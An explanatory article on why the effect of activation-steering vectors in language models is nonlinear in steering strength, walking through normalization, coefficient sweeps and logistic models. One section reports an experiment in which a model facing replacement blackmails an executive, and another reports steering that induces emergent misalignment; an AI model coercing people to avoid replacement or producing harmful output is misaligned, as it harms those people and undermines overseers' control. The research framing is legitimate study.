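# Why the effect of a steering vector is nonlinear in its strength

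## What it means to add a vector at a given strength

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each stage of its computation, represents each token by a long list of numbers called its activation, written h. To steer the model, a researcher picks a steering vector v, which is a fixed direction in the space of activations, for example one that separates flattering answers from frank ones. The researcher then multiplies v by a number α, the steering strength, and adds the product to the activations as the model runs.

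Doubling the strength of a steering vector rarely doubles its effect, even though the intervention is only an addition. Small strengths often change behaviour little, and somewhat larger ones change it quickly. At still larger strengths, the effect levels off or reverses, and the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, note that researchers have proposed many ways to choose the direction, but far less is known about how far to move along it. To find where the effect stops being proportional to the strength, we need to follow the added vector from the layer where it enters the model to the scoring of the output.

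### From activation to next token

The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design; Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for it. Every layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

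A layer, or transformer block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (FFN, or MLP in much of the literature) then works on each token separately. Neither part takes h as it stands. Each reads a normalized copy and adds its output back to the original, which keeps its size:

r = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = r + FFN(Norm(r))

After the last layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token t a score, its logit: y = Norm(h)Wᵀ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

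p(t) = exp(y(t)) / Σₛ exp(y(s)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Norm stands for one of two operations. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For one token's activation with d entries, the form that *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives, LayerNorm takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the entries and computes

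LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ.

Here ε is a tiny constant that guards against division by zero, and the model learns the gains γ and the biases β in training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling did the useful work and the recentring did not, and proposed the cheaper

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((1/d) Σⱼ hⱼ²).

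*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains that RMSNorm is LayerNorm without the mean subtraction and learned bias. With all gains at 1 and all biases at 0, LayerNorm turns the activation (1, 3, 5, 7) into about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53).

### The steering rule

At a chosen layer, steering replaces each selected activation according to

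h → h + αv.

A negative α pushes away from the concept. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made each vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient", typically below 15, and added it at a chosen position in a new prompt. With this vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

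One pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, and most later work averages over many examples. The result is the difference of means:

v = μ₊ − μ₋,

the mean activation on examples with the concept minus the mean on examples without it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from two-option questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and the researchers record the activation at that letter. Everything the two prompts share should cancel in the subtraction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked with free text instead. They collected 500 responses that a model wrote under instructions to display a concept, and set them against 500 that either displayed the opposite or came from an empty prompt.

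The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics. A close variant of the difference of means, which subtracts the average over all concepts, then had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. The combined score for concept, fluency and instruction-following fell by 46%. Adding a given length of such a vector moves the activation a much shorter distance along the concept direction.

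The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. This gives a reason to look for a vector v, but it does not determine how the output changes as activations move further along v.

The rule also doesn't specify where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with α = 1 and α = −1, adding the vector at every token after the user's prompt, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added it at all positions of the prompt. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities, and in some experiments steered only the tokens that described one of the activities, across several middle layers. Two experiments with the same v and the same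 α can therefore change the activations by quite different total amounts. Adding the same vector at every token also differs from putting an instruction in the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that prompting shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and leaves them almost unchanged at others.

### Why the coefficient is a poor unit

The number α means little unless one knows the lengths of v and h. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that papers conventionally report coefficients in raw activation units, without adjusting them between models.

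The length of v depends on the examples, because individual differences that point in different directions partly cancel and make their mean shorter. In the datasets that steered worst in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector. For those datasets, α = 1 moves an activation less than a quarter of the typical distance between a positive example and its negative counterpart. When the differences point in similar directions, α = 1 covers most of that distance.

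The length of h varies even more. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the mean length of activations over prompt tokens in three models, at the layer where they steered. It was about 1577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The useful quantity is therefore the relative strength, the length of the push divided by the length of the activation that receives it:

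k = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Relative strength is calculated with the absolute value of α when α is negative. A push of length 10 has a relative strength of about 0.006 in the Qwen model, 0.013 in the Gemma model and 0.29 in the Llama model, so the same push can be negligible in one model and substantial in another.

For difference-of-means vectors, α = 1 is often a modest push by this measure. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model along emotional directions, using vectors with lengths of 33 to 59 against activations of roughly 244 to 391, so α = 1 corresponds to a k of about one seventh. The paper does not measure strength in whole activation lengths because one such unit would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in its data.

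Papers also define k differently. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the push by the average activation length over a calibration set. Sofroniew and colleagues divide by the average over a large dataset, so their "strength 0.5" is a push half as long as a typical activation. Xenos and colleagues scale the push to the length of each token's own activation. The choice matters because activation lengths vary between tokens in the same model. In the Qwen model, the mean length drops from 1577 on prompt tokens to about 840 on generated tokens, so a fixed push of length 1000 gives k ≈ 0.63 on the average prompt token and k ≈ 1.19 on the average generated one.

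The value of k doesn't determine the outcome either, because it measures the size of the step but not the starting point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes adding αv in general for ignoring how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context. Adding the same vector at the same strength can therefore lead to different results for a prompt the model was already about to refuse and one it was about to answer.

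### Four places to look for a straight line

"Linear in strength" can refer to at least four quantities, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

Adding αv moves the activation at the steered layer in a straight line as α increases, and the activation's projection onto the direction of v grows by exactly ‖v‖ per unit of α. This linearity follows from vector addition alone, so it provides no information about the model.

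Further on come the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two alternatives, say the answers A and B. The softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels, which leaves a difference of logits:

log(p(A) / p(B)) = y(A) − y(B).

Suppose a model added αv to the final hidden state h just before the unembedding matrix, with no normalization in between. Its logits would be (h + αv)Wᵀ, so the log-odds between any two tokens would change linearly with α. This is the only place where the architecture comes close to guaranteeing a linear effect. Even there, a real model's final normalization makes the effect nonlinear, because it turns the addition into something close to a rotation.

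The third quantity is probability. Between two alternatives, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), and because p has to stay between 0 and 1, a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in probability. Raj scores behaviour by converting the logits of the two answer options into a probability for the option that shows the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues likewise report the probability of the matching answer, averaged over 50 held-out questions. If the answer switches at a different strength for each question, this average can rise gradually even when the curve for each question is steep.

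The last quantity is a score for a whole response, usually given by a second language model acting as a judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses ratings from 0 to 100, along with the projection of the activation and the model's decision, such as how many dollars it shared. A response contains many tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it, and the judge's scale has a minimum and a maximum.

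A made-up example shows how much the choice of level can matter. Suppose v has length 1, and the log-odds of a concept word against a neutral word are −6 at α = 0 and rise by 2 for every unit of α. In each response, the model chooses between the two words twenty times, independently each time. A judge marks the concept as present if the concept word appears at least once.

| α | Distance moved | Log-odds | Probability on one occasion | Chance that the judge marks the concept as present |
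|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 12% | 92% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 88% | over 99.9% |

The values in the second and third columns change linearly with α. The probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply, and the judge's verdict has stopped changing by the time the probability reaches 50%. Someone who plotted only the last column would conclude that steering saturates at α = 2, although nothing inside this imaginary model saturates there.

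The opposite distortion can also occur. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a score based on sampled responses can look flat even when the probabilities of concept words rise many times over, because the words remain too rare to appear in the sample.

Raj's experiments suggest that a steering vector's effect at one level of measurement may not predict its effect at another. On held-out two-option questions, the interventions that Raj had selected and then frozen shifted the probability of the target behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average. A judge then scored free-form responses from 0 to 4 under a subset of the same settings. Sycophancy scores followed the intended order, at 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive. Hallucination scores, however, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with either sign of α. The comparison rests on only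 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj did not check the judge against human raters. The task also changed along with the measure, so the level of measurement may not fully explain the disagreement.

### Why a sum does not make the output linear

A steering vector's effect can be nonlinear in its strength even though the residual stream has what Elhage and colleagues call "a deeply linear structure". They are describing how layers read from the stream and write to it. They were analysing small models without feed-forward networks, and in a footnote they treat layer normalization as a constant rescaling that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Under steering the rescaling is not constant, because the added vector changes the length of the activation.

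*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the same phrase, examines what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. A late activation is the sum of all earlier contributions, each with a weight of one. This is still true after we add v at a middle layer, and neither v nor the contributions from before that point change. But the later terms in the sum do change, because the model computes them from an altered input through feed-forward networks, normalization and attention, none of which is linear.

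Suppose a stream holds a single number, initially 0, and one later unit reads that number, x, and adds max(0, x − 3) to it. Steering by 2 gives a final value of 2, steering by 4 gives 5, and steering by 8 gives 13. Each result is the sum of the steering strength and the unit's output, but each doubling of the strength more than doubles the result.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits of a full transformer in a form that keeps these pieces apart:

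y = Norm(h + αv + R(α))Wᵀ.

The residual stream carries the term αv directly to the end of the network. R(α) is everything that the layers after the intervention add in response, and it can depend on α in any way those layers allow. Norm then acts on the total. The formula allows a nearly linear response over some range of α, and additive interventions do work to a useful extent. The note on the residual stream suggests that training with residual connections may favour nearly linear functions, but treats this as an empirical regularity that has to be demonstrated for each method.

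## Coefficient sweeps: the curves that experimenters measure

In a coefficient sweep, the experimenter changes only the steering strength, α, and keeps the model, steering vector, layer and prompts fixed. The model generates a batch of responses at each value of α, and the experimenter usually scores them for both the target behaviour, such as flattery, threats or refusal, and the quality of the text. The quality score is needed because the target behaviour can also disappear when the model stops producing sentences.

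### The Eiffel Tower sweep

In May 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to do the same for the Eiffel Tower with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both experiments took the steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, match a recognisable concept. At layer 15, near the middle of Llama's 32 layers, Louapre found one feature that clearly stood for the Eiffel Tower.

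The sweep used 50 prompts from a set of everyday instructions, with responses of up to 256 tokens. A second language model gave each response three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and being fluent. Louapre also tracked measures that take less compute, including how improbable the text was under the unsteered model and how many of its three-word sequences were repeats.

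At low coefficients, the concept grade stayed at zero, and the grades for instruction-following and fluency stayed close to 2. In a middle range, the steered model began to mention the tower, and the other two grades dropped abruptly, which Louapre describes as a threshold effect. The threshold was roughly half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or k ≈ 0.5. At higher coefficients, the model produced strings such as "E E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower, so the concept grade fell again, and fluency and instruction-following went to zero.

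Only a narrow range of coefficients worked, and even those didn't work very well. At the best coefficient, the average grades were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction-following and 1.0 for fluency. That coefficient was about twice 4.77, the highest value the feature had reached on its training text. On a larger set of 400 prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens, the averages were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower did better on every measure, scoring 1.55 for fluency.

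Louapre chose the best coefficient by the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero for any response that gets a zero on any of them. Its average over the 400 prompts was 0.44 for the steered model and 1.67 for the prompted one. The harmonic mean of the steered model's three average grades (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78) is about 1.0, more than twice as high as 0.44. Since the possible grades are 0, 1 and 2, a response with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56% of the steered responses must have got a zero on at least one criterion. The moderate averages come largely from mixing responses that did well on different criteria.

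A coefficient that suits one prompt can be too strong or too weak for another. Louapre tried two prompts by hand on a public website for steering models. When asked "Who are you?", the model presented itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and fell into repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8, apart from a possible leaning towards French food and culture, but clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

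Anthropic had reported steering Claude at 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation, which here would mean coefficients of about 25 to 50. Louapre got gibberish almost every time above 20, and could not explain why such strong steering had worked on Claude. Clamping the feature to a fixed value, instead of adding to it, made the concept appear more often without further loss of fluency. The best coefficient is also uncertain, because with 50 prompts and coarse grades the curve was very noisy.

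### The same sweep for many behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, ran a much broader sweep on Llama 3.1 8B, also at layer 15, with difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours. These included capital letters, pirate talk, neuroticism, deception and the manner of Marie Curie. They varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses. On average, the trait score followed an inverted U, peaking at low to moderate coefficients. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient grew and approached zero at the top of the range.

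This difference in shape suggests that the trait score eventually falls, giving the inverted U, simply because less of the text is coherent enough to express the trait. The strength at which steering stopped helping varied by behaviour, though. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, improved with stronger steering, perhaps because a habit such as double spacing can survive in text that makes little sense. Imitations of public figures lost quality at lower strengths and did worst overall.

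Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to build the vector for each behaviour, and they plot the result for one persona, the vegan advocate. Vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients and broke the text only at higher coefficients, which they attribute to the greater stability of a large sample. But they found that the difference between the positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples. At the same coefficient, a shorter vector changes the activations less, so some of the apparent tolerance may come from the vector's shorter length.

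Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, looked at summaries, where there is a source text to check the output against. They steered thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, at eleven strengths from −5 to 5, and usually scored 250 summaries per setting. For the smallest Llama model, summarizing news articles, the mean scores were:

| Strength | Topic | Sentiment | Readability (lower is simpler) | Toxicity |
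|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 6.69 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 | 0.10 |

Each column has its own vector. The first unit of positive steering raised the topic score by 0.02, and the second raised it by 0.09. Sentiment rose by 0.28 and then by 0.59, but under negative steering it moved almost in proportion to strength, by 0.22 and then 0.25. Readability scores reversed direction between strengths 1 and 2. Their spread doubled over the same step, from 2.8 to 5.7, so the reversal may reflect damaged text more than a return to difficult prose. In the wider sweep, topic scores rose up to a strength of 2 but were lower at 5. Braun and colleagues tested no strengths in between, so the position of the peak is unknown.

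They describe two stages of damage. First the model generates made-up facts that suit the target, more so when the target concerns content, such as sentiment, than when it concerns style. At higher strengths it repeats words associated with the steering direction. The first stage is easy to miss in a sweep because a false but cheerful summary can score well on both sentiment and fluency. Larger models were more resistant to both kinds of damage.

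Toxicity behaved differently from the other three properties. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it stayed flat until a strength of about 2, although the quality of the summaries had already dropped substantially at strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute the delay to safety training. They suggest that toxic text appears only once steering has moved activations outside the range where that training works, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

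The strength at which a behaviour appears also depends on what the prompt asks for, so a threshold measured in a sweep is specific to the prompts used as well as the vector. When Braun and colleagues combined steering with a prompt that encouraged toxic language, the 3-billion-parameter Llama became strongly toxic at moderate strengths, which neither method achieved alone. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one.

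### How much behaviour fits in before the text breaks

A sweep can also be plotted with one score against the other, which removes the arbitrary coefficient from the plot. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) does this for a task with a clear right answer. The model writes one question about a given topic, and steering alone determines which of seven kinds it should be. The kinds include questions about causes, consequences, evidence and alternatives. A judge model decides which kind each question is and grades its fluency and form from 0 to 5.

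In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steered at one middle layer and tested on 200 topics, the share of questions of the intended kind rose with the coefficient for all seven kinds, but the fluency grade fell at large coefficients. Regardless of fluency, the share peaked above 90% for four kinds, at about 70% for two and at about 60% for one. Among settings with an average fluency grade of at least 4.5, the share still reached 97% for questions about consequences, but only 44% for questions about causes.

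Morise tentatively suggests that the model seldom asks about causes without steering, so it has to move further from its normal output to ask about them. This would also fit the delay in the toxicity curve. But the kind of question can't fully explain the result, because the same task gave a much better tradeoff between steering and fluency in Gemma 2 9B. With steering at layer 31 of 42, all seven kinds of question reached at least 80% with a fluency grade of 4.9 or more, and questions about causes reached 100%.

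These results look better than those of a routine sweep would, because Morise built the vectors to limit their departure from ordinary text and reported the best coefficient for each kind of vector. The coefficients can't be compared across the two models, because the range of the Gemma sweep, −180 to 300, partly reflects how Gemma's sparse autoencoder scales its features.

### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

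The steering coefficient can also be negative, and the effects of positive and negative coefficients need not be symmetric. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic, humorous and passionate ones. A judge model graded the trait and the coherence of each response from 0 to 100, across 200 responses per trait and five runs. Coherence eventually fell in both directions, but it collapsed at smaller strengths and more steeply when the researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. This held for all six personas in both models.

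Their explanation is that suppression moves the model towards neutral answers, which it often produces, while amplification moves it towards text it rarely writes. On this account, the sign of α doesn't matter in itself. Making a habitually cheerful model gloomier would do more damage than making it more cheerful, even if the experimenter called the gloomier direction suppression.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small single-author experiment, shows a similar asymmetry in one behaviour. Gemma 3 12B plays an assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmails the executive in about two thirds of runs. The author of *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* built a vector from pairs of sentences describing the same situation in desperate and in calm terms, and added it at layer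 16:

| Strength | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (calmer) | 0% | 73% |
| −1 | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 (more desperate) | 0% | 7% |

The blackmail rate was zero at both ends. Most of the responses at −2 made sense and contained no blackmail, but the rate at 2 was zero because hardly any responses made sense. Someone who plotted only the middle column would see an inverted U and might conclude that extreme desperation makes the model behave well.

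As a control, which most sweeps lack, the experiment tested four random directions of the same length as the push at ±2. None of them left any coherent output, so the 73% at −2 cannot be explained by the push being too short to do harm. The claim that desperation raises the rate is not well supported, because each setting had only 15 to 20 runs, and with 15 runs, rates of 67% and 80% differ by only two runs. The drop from 67% to 13% is large enough to take seriously, though.

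The steering strength at which quality appears to collapse can depend on how it is measured. Izawa and colleagues also tested the steered models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores stayed within 0.5% of normal for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the quality of free responses had already collapsed. Perplexity did not reliably track the collapse, and scores on an instruction-following test fell only modestly and too late to signal it. MMLU scores may hold up at higher strengths because each answer requires little more than one correct letter.

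Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and political views, at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. Steering within the range could still have large effects. For example, steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

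Anthropic called this range the "sweet spot". It was an early sign that a usable range exists, but its limits apply only to one model and one way of scaling features. In the summarization sweep, for example, a strength of 5 was already destructive. Anthropic based the range mainly on multiple-choice accuracy, so it may also have been too wide for free text, although Anthropic reported a similar pattern after reading samples of the output.

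### Curves that turn back

The sharpest recent curve comes from *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and added the mean difference between their activations to the original model as the steering vector.

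The sweep used 313 harmful requests, with steering applied to all of the first sixteen layers. A response counted as misaligned if it was judged harmful and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. The share of misaligned responses was 0.32% at a strength of 1, 8.63% at 2, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5.

The coherence condition accounts for much of the decline. All 313 responses passed it at a strength of 1, but only 63 did at 3 and 4 at 5. Of the 63 coherent responses at a strength of 3, 40 (63%) were harmful. So the model had not become safer, and Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline as a recovery of safe behaviour. These 63 responses may not be typical, though, because the requests that still got coherent answers at that strength could differ from the rest.

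On the ascent, increasing the strength by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5, more than quadrupled the rate. Cao and colleagues write that their observations "do not establish a universal optimal strength or a phase transition". A phase transition is an abrupt change of state at a critical value, like water freezing.

Converting the rates to log-odds supports their caution. The rates at strengths 1, 2 and 2.5 correspond to log-odds of about −5.7, −2.4 and −0.5, a rise of 3.4 per unit between the first two points and 3.7 per unit between the last two. The three points lie close to a straight line, so an ordinary S-shaped curve would produce the apparent jump without any critical value. This doesn't prove that the curve is smooth, because the first point rests on a single response and nobody measured the strengths in between.

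In the same study, the effect of a given strength also depended on which layers the researchers steered, so it was not a property of the vector alone. When they steered layers 0 to 15, a strength of 3 was past the peak, and 12.78% of responses were misaligned. When they steered only layers 22 to 25 at the same strength, 33.55% were misaligned.

In all these cases, the text breaks down as the curve falls. If the curve fell while the text stayed fluent, that would be stronger evidence that the vector's meaning to the model changes with strength, because damage could not explain the fall. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a result close to this. The model is a mixture of experts, which runs only part of its network for each token. It acts as an agent, and the vectors target five of its traits.

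For two of the traits, autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength and then dropped sharply. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering suppressed the model's questions to the user but did not replace them with any other action. For the fifth trait, eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse. At higher strengths, the model's formatting became unstable before the model switched to a new, stable behaviour with qualitatively different output.

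The paper calls this a phase transition. Accumulating damage is a poor explanation for output that becomes stable again at a higher coefficient. But the result covers only one trait in one model, and the output wasn't fluent throughout, because its formatting broke down at intermediate coefficients.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* also argues that coherence depends on the direction of the push as well as its size. At a coefficient of 3, the model's output stays coherent with the autonomy vector but collapses with the deference vector. But the deference vector is 2.7 times as long (28.54 against 10.58), so the same coefficient gives a larger push, and the comparison doesn't isolate direction. The random vectors in the blackmail experiment are better evidence, because they had the same length as the vector that left most responses coherent.

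### Smooth averages and sharp thresholds

Almost every curve in this section is an average over prompts, and an average can be smooth when none of the curves behind it are. Suppose that each of n prompts switches from no effect to full effect at its own threshold τᵢ. The average effect at strength α is then the fraction of prompts whose threshold lies at or below it:

P(α) = (number of prompts with τᵢ ≤ α) / n.

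The slope of this curve depends only on how the thresholds are spread out. P(α) climbs steeply if they are bunched together and gently if they are widely scattered, even though the response to each prompt jumps. The height and slope of the average are therefore poor evidence of how abruptly the model responds to any one prompt.

The upper limit varies between prompts too. In a hypothetical set of five prompts, each succeeds completely over a range of three units, fails below it, and produces gibberish once the strength reaches the end of the range. The ranges start at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The average success rate is 20% at a strength of 6, 40% at 7, and 60% at 8, 9 and 10, then drops to 40% at 11, 20% at 12 and zero at 13. The average forms a gentle inverted U that never exceeds 60%, even though each prompt has a strength at which it succeeds completely. The two prompts that Louapre tried by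 hand behave like members of such a set.

Louapre also saw this kind of spread in the sweep itself, where some prompts gave good results while others failed completely at the same coefficient. Thresholds that differ between prompts would produce that pattern, but so would chance, because the model was choosing its words at random from the predicted probabilities. One response per prompt can't distinguish these explanations, so an experimenter would have to sample many responses to the same prompt at each strength. If the prompt has a sharp threshold, nearly all of its responses will change at about the same strength. If the change is gradual, only some of the responses will show the behaviour at intermediate strengths.

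Experimenters can also measure the threshold for each prompt and report thresholds instead of averages. *Genesis Steering* (2026) does this for refusal, recording the lowest dose at which each prompt flips. In units of the original difference-of-means vectors, the median prompt from a set of harmful requests flipped at coefficients between 0.82 and 2.46 in Tülu-3-8B, depending on the vector, and between 0.87 and 2.49 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Much of that range came from differences in the vectors' lengths, and the doses differed little once the vectors had the same length. These figures are medians, so they show how much the vectors differ but not how widely the thresholds vary across prompts.

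Opposite effects on different prompts can also cancel in the average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect on some samples and the opposite effect on others. If enough responses shift in the opposite direction, the average curve will be shallow even though individual responses change a good deal.

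### When a flat curve comes from a bad vector

A curve that stays flat at every strength can mean that the model is hard to steer or that the vector doesn't represent the concept. *Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by bamdad, shows how to check with a small test. The author used one recipe to build a vector for each concept in each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and ran every setting with three random seeds. A rough measure based on word choice scored how formal the output was.

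The formality curve differed across the three models. In Qwen the effect peaked at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055 and then reversed as the text degenerated. In Llama it kept climbing until the text became incoherent, so the best usable setting was the highest strength that still produced coherent text, about 0.2. In Mistral the curve was flat in both directions. Formality never rose above its starting value, and it barely fell under negative steering even though it had plenty of room to fall.

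bamdad then rebuilt the vectors from different random subsets of the example pairs and compared their directions. With 90% of the pairs, the formality vectors for Qwen had an average cosine of 0.97 with each other, and those for Llama 0.83, so the recipe was finding much the same direction each time. For Mistral, with 70% of the pairs, the cosines between rebuilt vectors were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. The direction changed sign from one attempt to the next. A sentiment vector for the same model, from the same share of the data, was stable at 0.95 and steered normally.

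So the flat curve is weak evidence of how Mistral responds to a push towards formality, since it probably never received one. It is less clear whether more examples would have produced a working vector. bamdad thinks not, because the signs flipped, but reports the Mistral check only for the 70% subsets. At that size, the Qwen formality vectors had also become less consistent, with a cosine of 0.64.

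The difference between Qwen and Llama is suggestive at best, because a test with one formality vector per model can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the particular vector, even if both vectors are stable. The Llama result also shows that relative strength, although a better unit than α, doesn't give a universal threshold. In this test, coherence in Llama-3.1-8B broke down somewhere above a k of 0.2, while in the Eiffel Tower sweep the instruction-tuned version of the same model had hardly begun to respond at that strength.

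## What simplified models predict: straight lines in log-odds, S-curves in probability

Many measured curves start flat, climb steeply and flatten again. If each unit of steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds of a behaviour, the softmax at the output is enough to produce this shape.

Take a behaviour whose log-odds are −4 without steering and rise by 2 per unit of α:

| α | Log-odds | Probability | Gain from the last unit |
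|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Doubling α from 1 to 2 makes the total gain almost five times as large. Doubling it from 2 to 4 only doubles the gain, and doubling it again to 8 adds less than 0.02. If a is the slope of the log-odds, the slope of the probability is

dp/dα = a · p · (1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the curve in the example is about 14 times as steep in the middle as at α = 0.

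A rarer behaviour follows the same curve, shifted to the right. If its log-odds start at −8 (a probability of about 0.0003), it needs two more units of strength to reach any given probability.

Probability rises whenever the log-odds rise, so the softmax cannot produce the inverted U seen in many coefficient sweeps. The decline must have another cause, such as damage to the generated text.

### Steering as a change of prior belief

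Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain the straight line by treating a language model as if it held beliefs. The belief concerns a concept c, for instance a psychopathic persona, as against its absence c′. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of c after a prompt x are a sum:

log(p(c|x) / p(c′|x)) = log(p(c) / p(c′)) + log(p(x|c) / p(x|c′)).

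The term with p(c) is the prior, or how likely the concept was before the prompt. The term with p(x|c) is the evidence from the prompt. On this account, examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering shifts the prior by the same amount for every prompt.

The constant shift follows from the linear representation hypothesis. Write the activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, h = Σ βᵢdᵢ, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose also that a logistic classifier can read the concept from the activation, so that its log-odds are w·h + b, and that w points along the concept's own direction d. Taking w = d for simplicity, adding αd to the activation gives

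d·(h + αd) + b = (d·h + b) + α‖d‖².

The term in brackets is the log-odds without steering. Steering adds aα to it, where a = ‖d‖², regardless of the prompt. In experiments, researchers use difference-of-means vectors, which only approximate d, so Bigelow and colleagues estimate a from the data.

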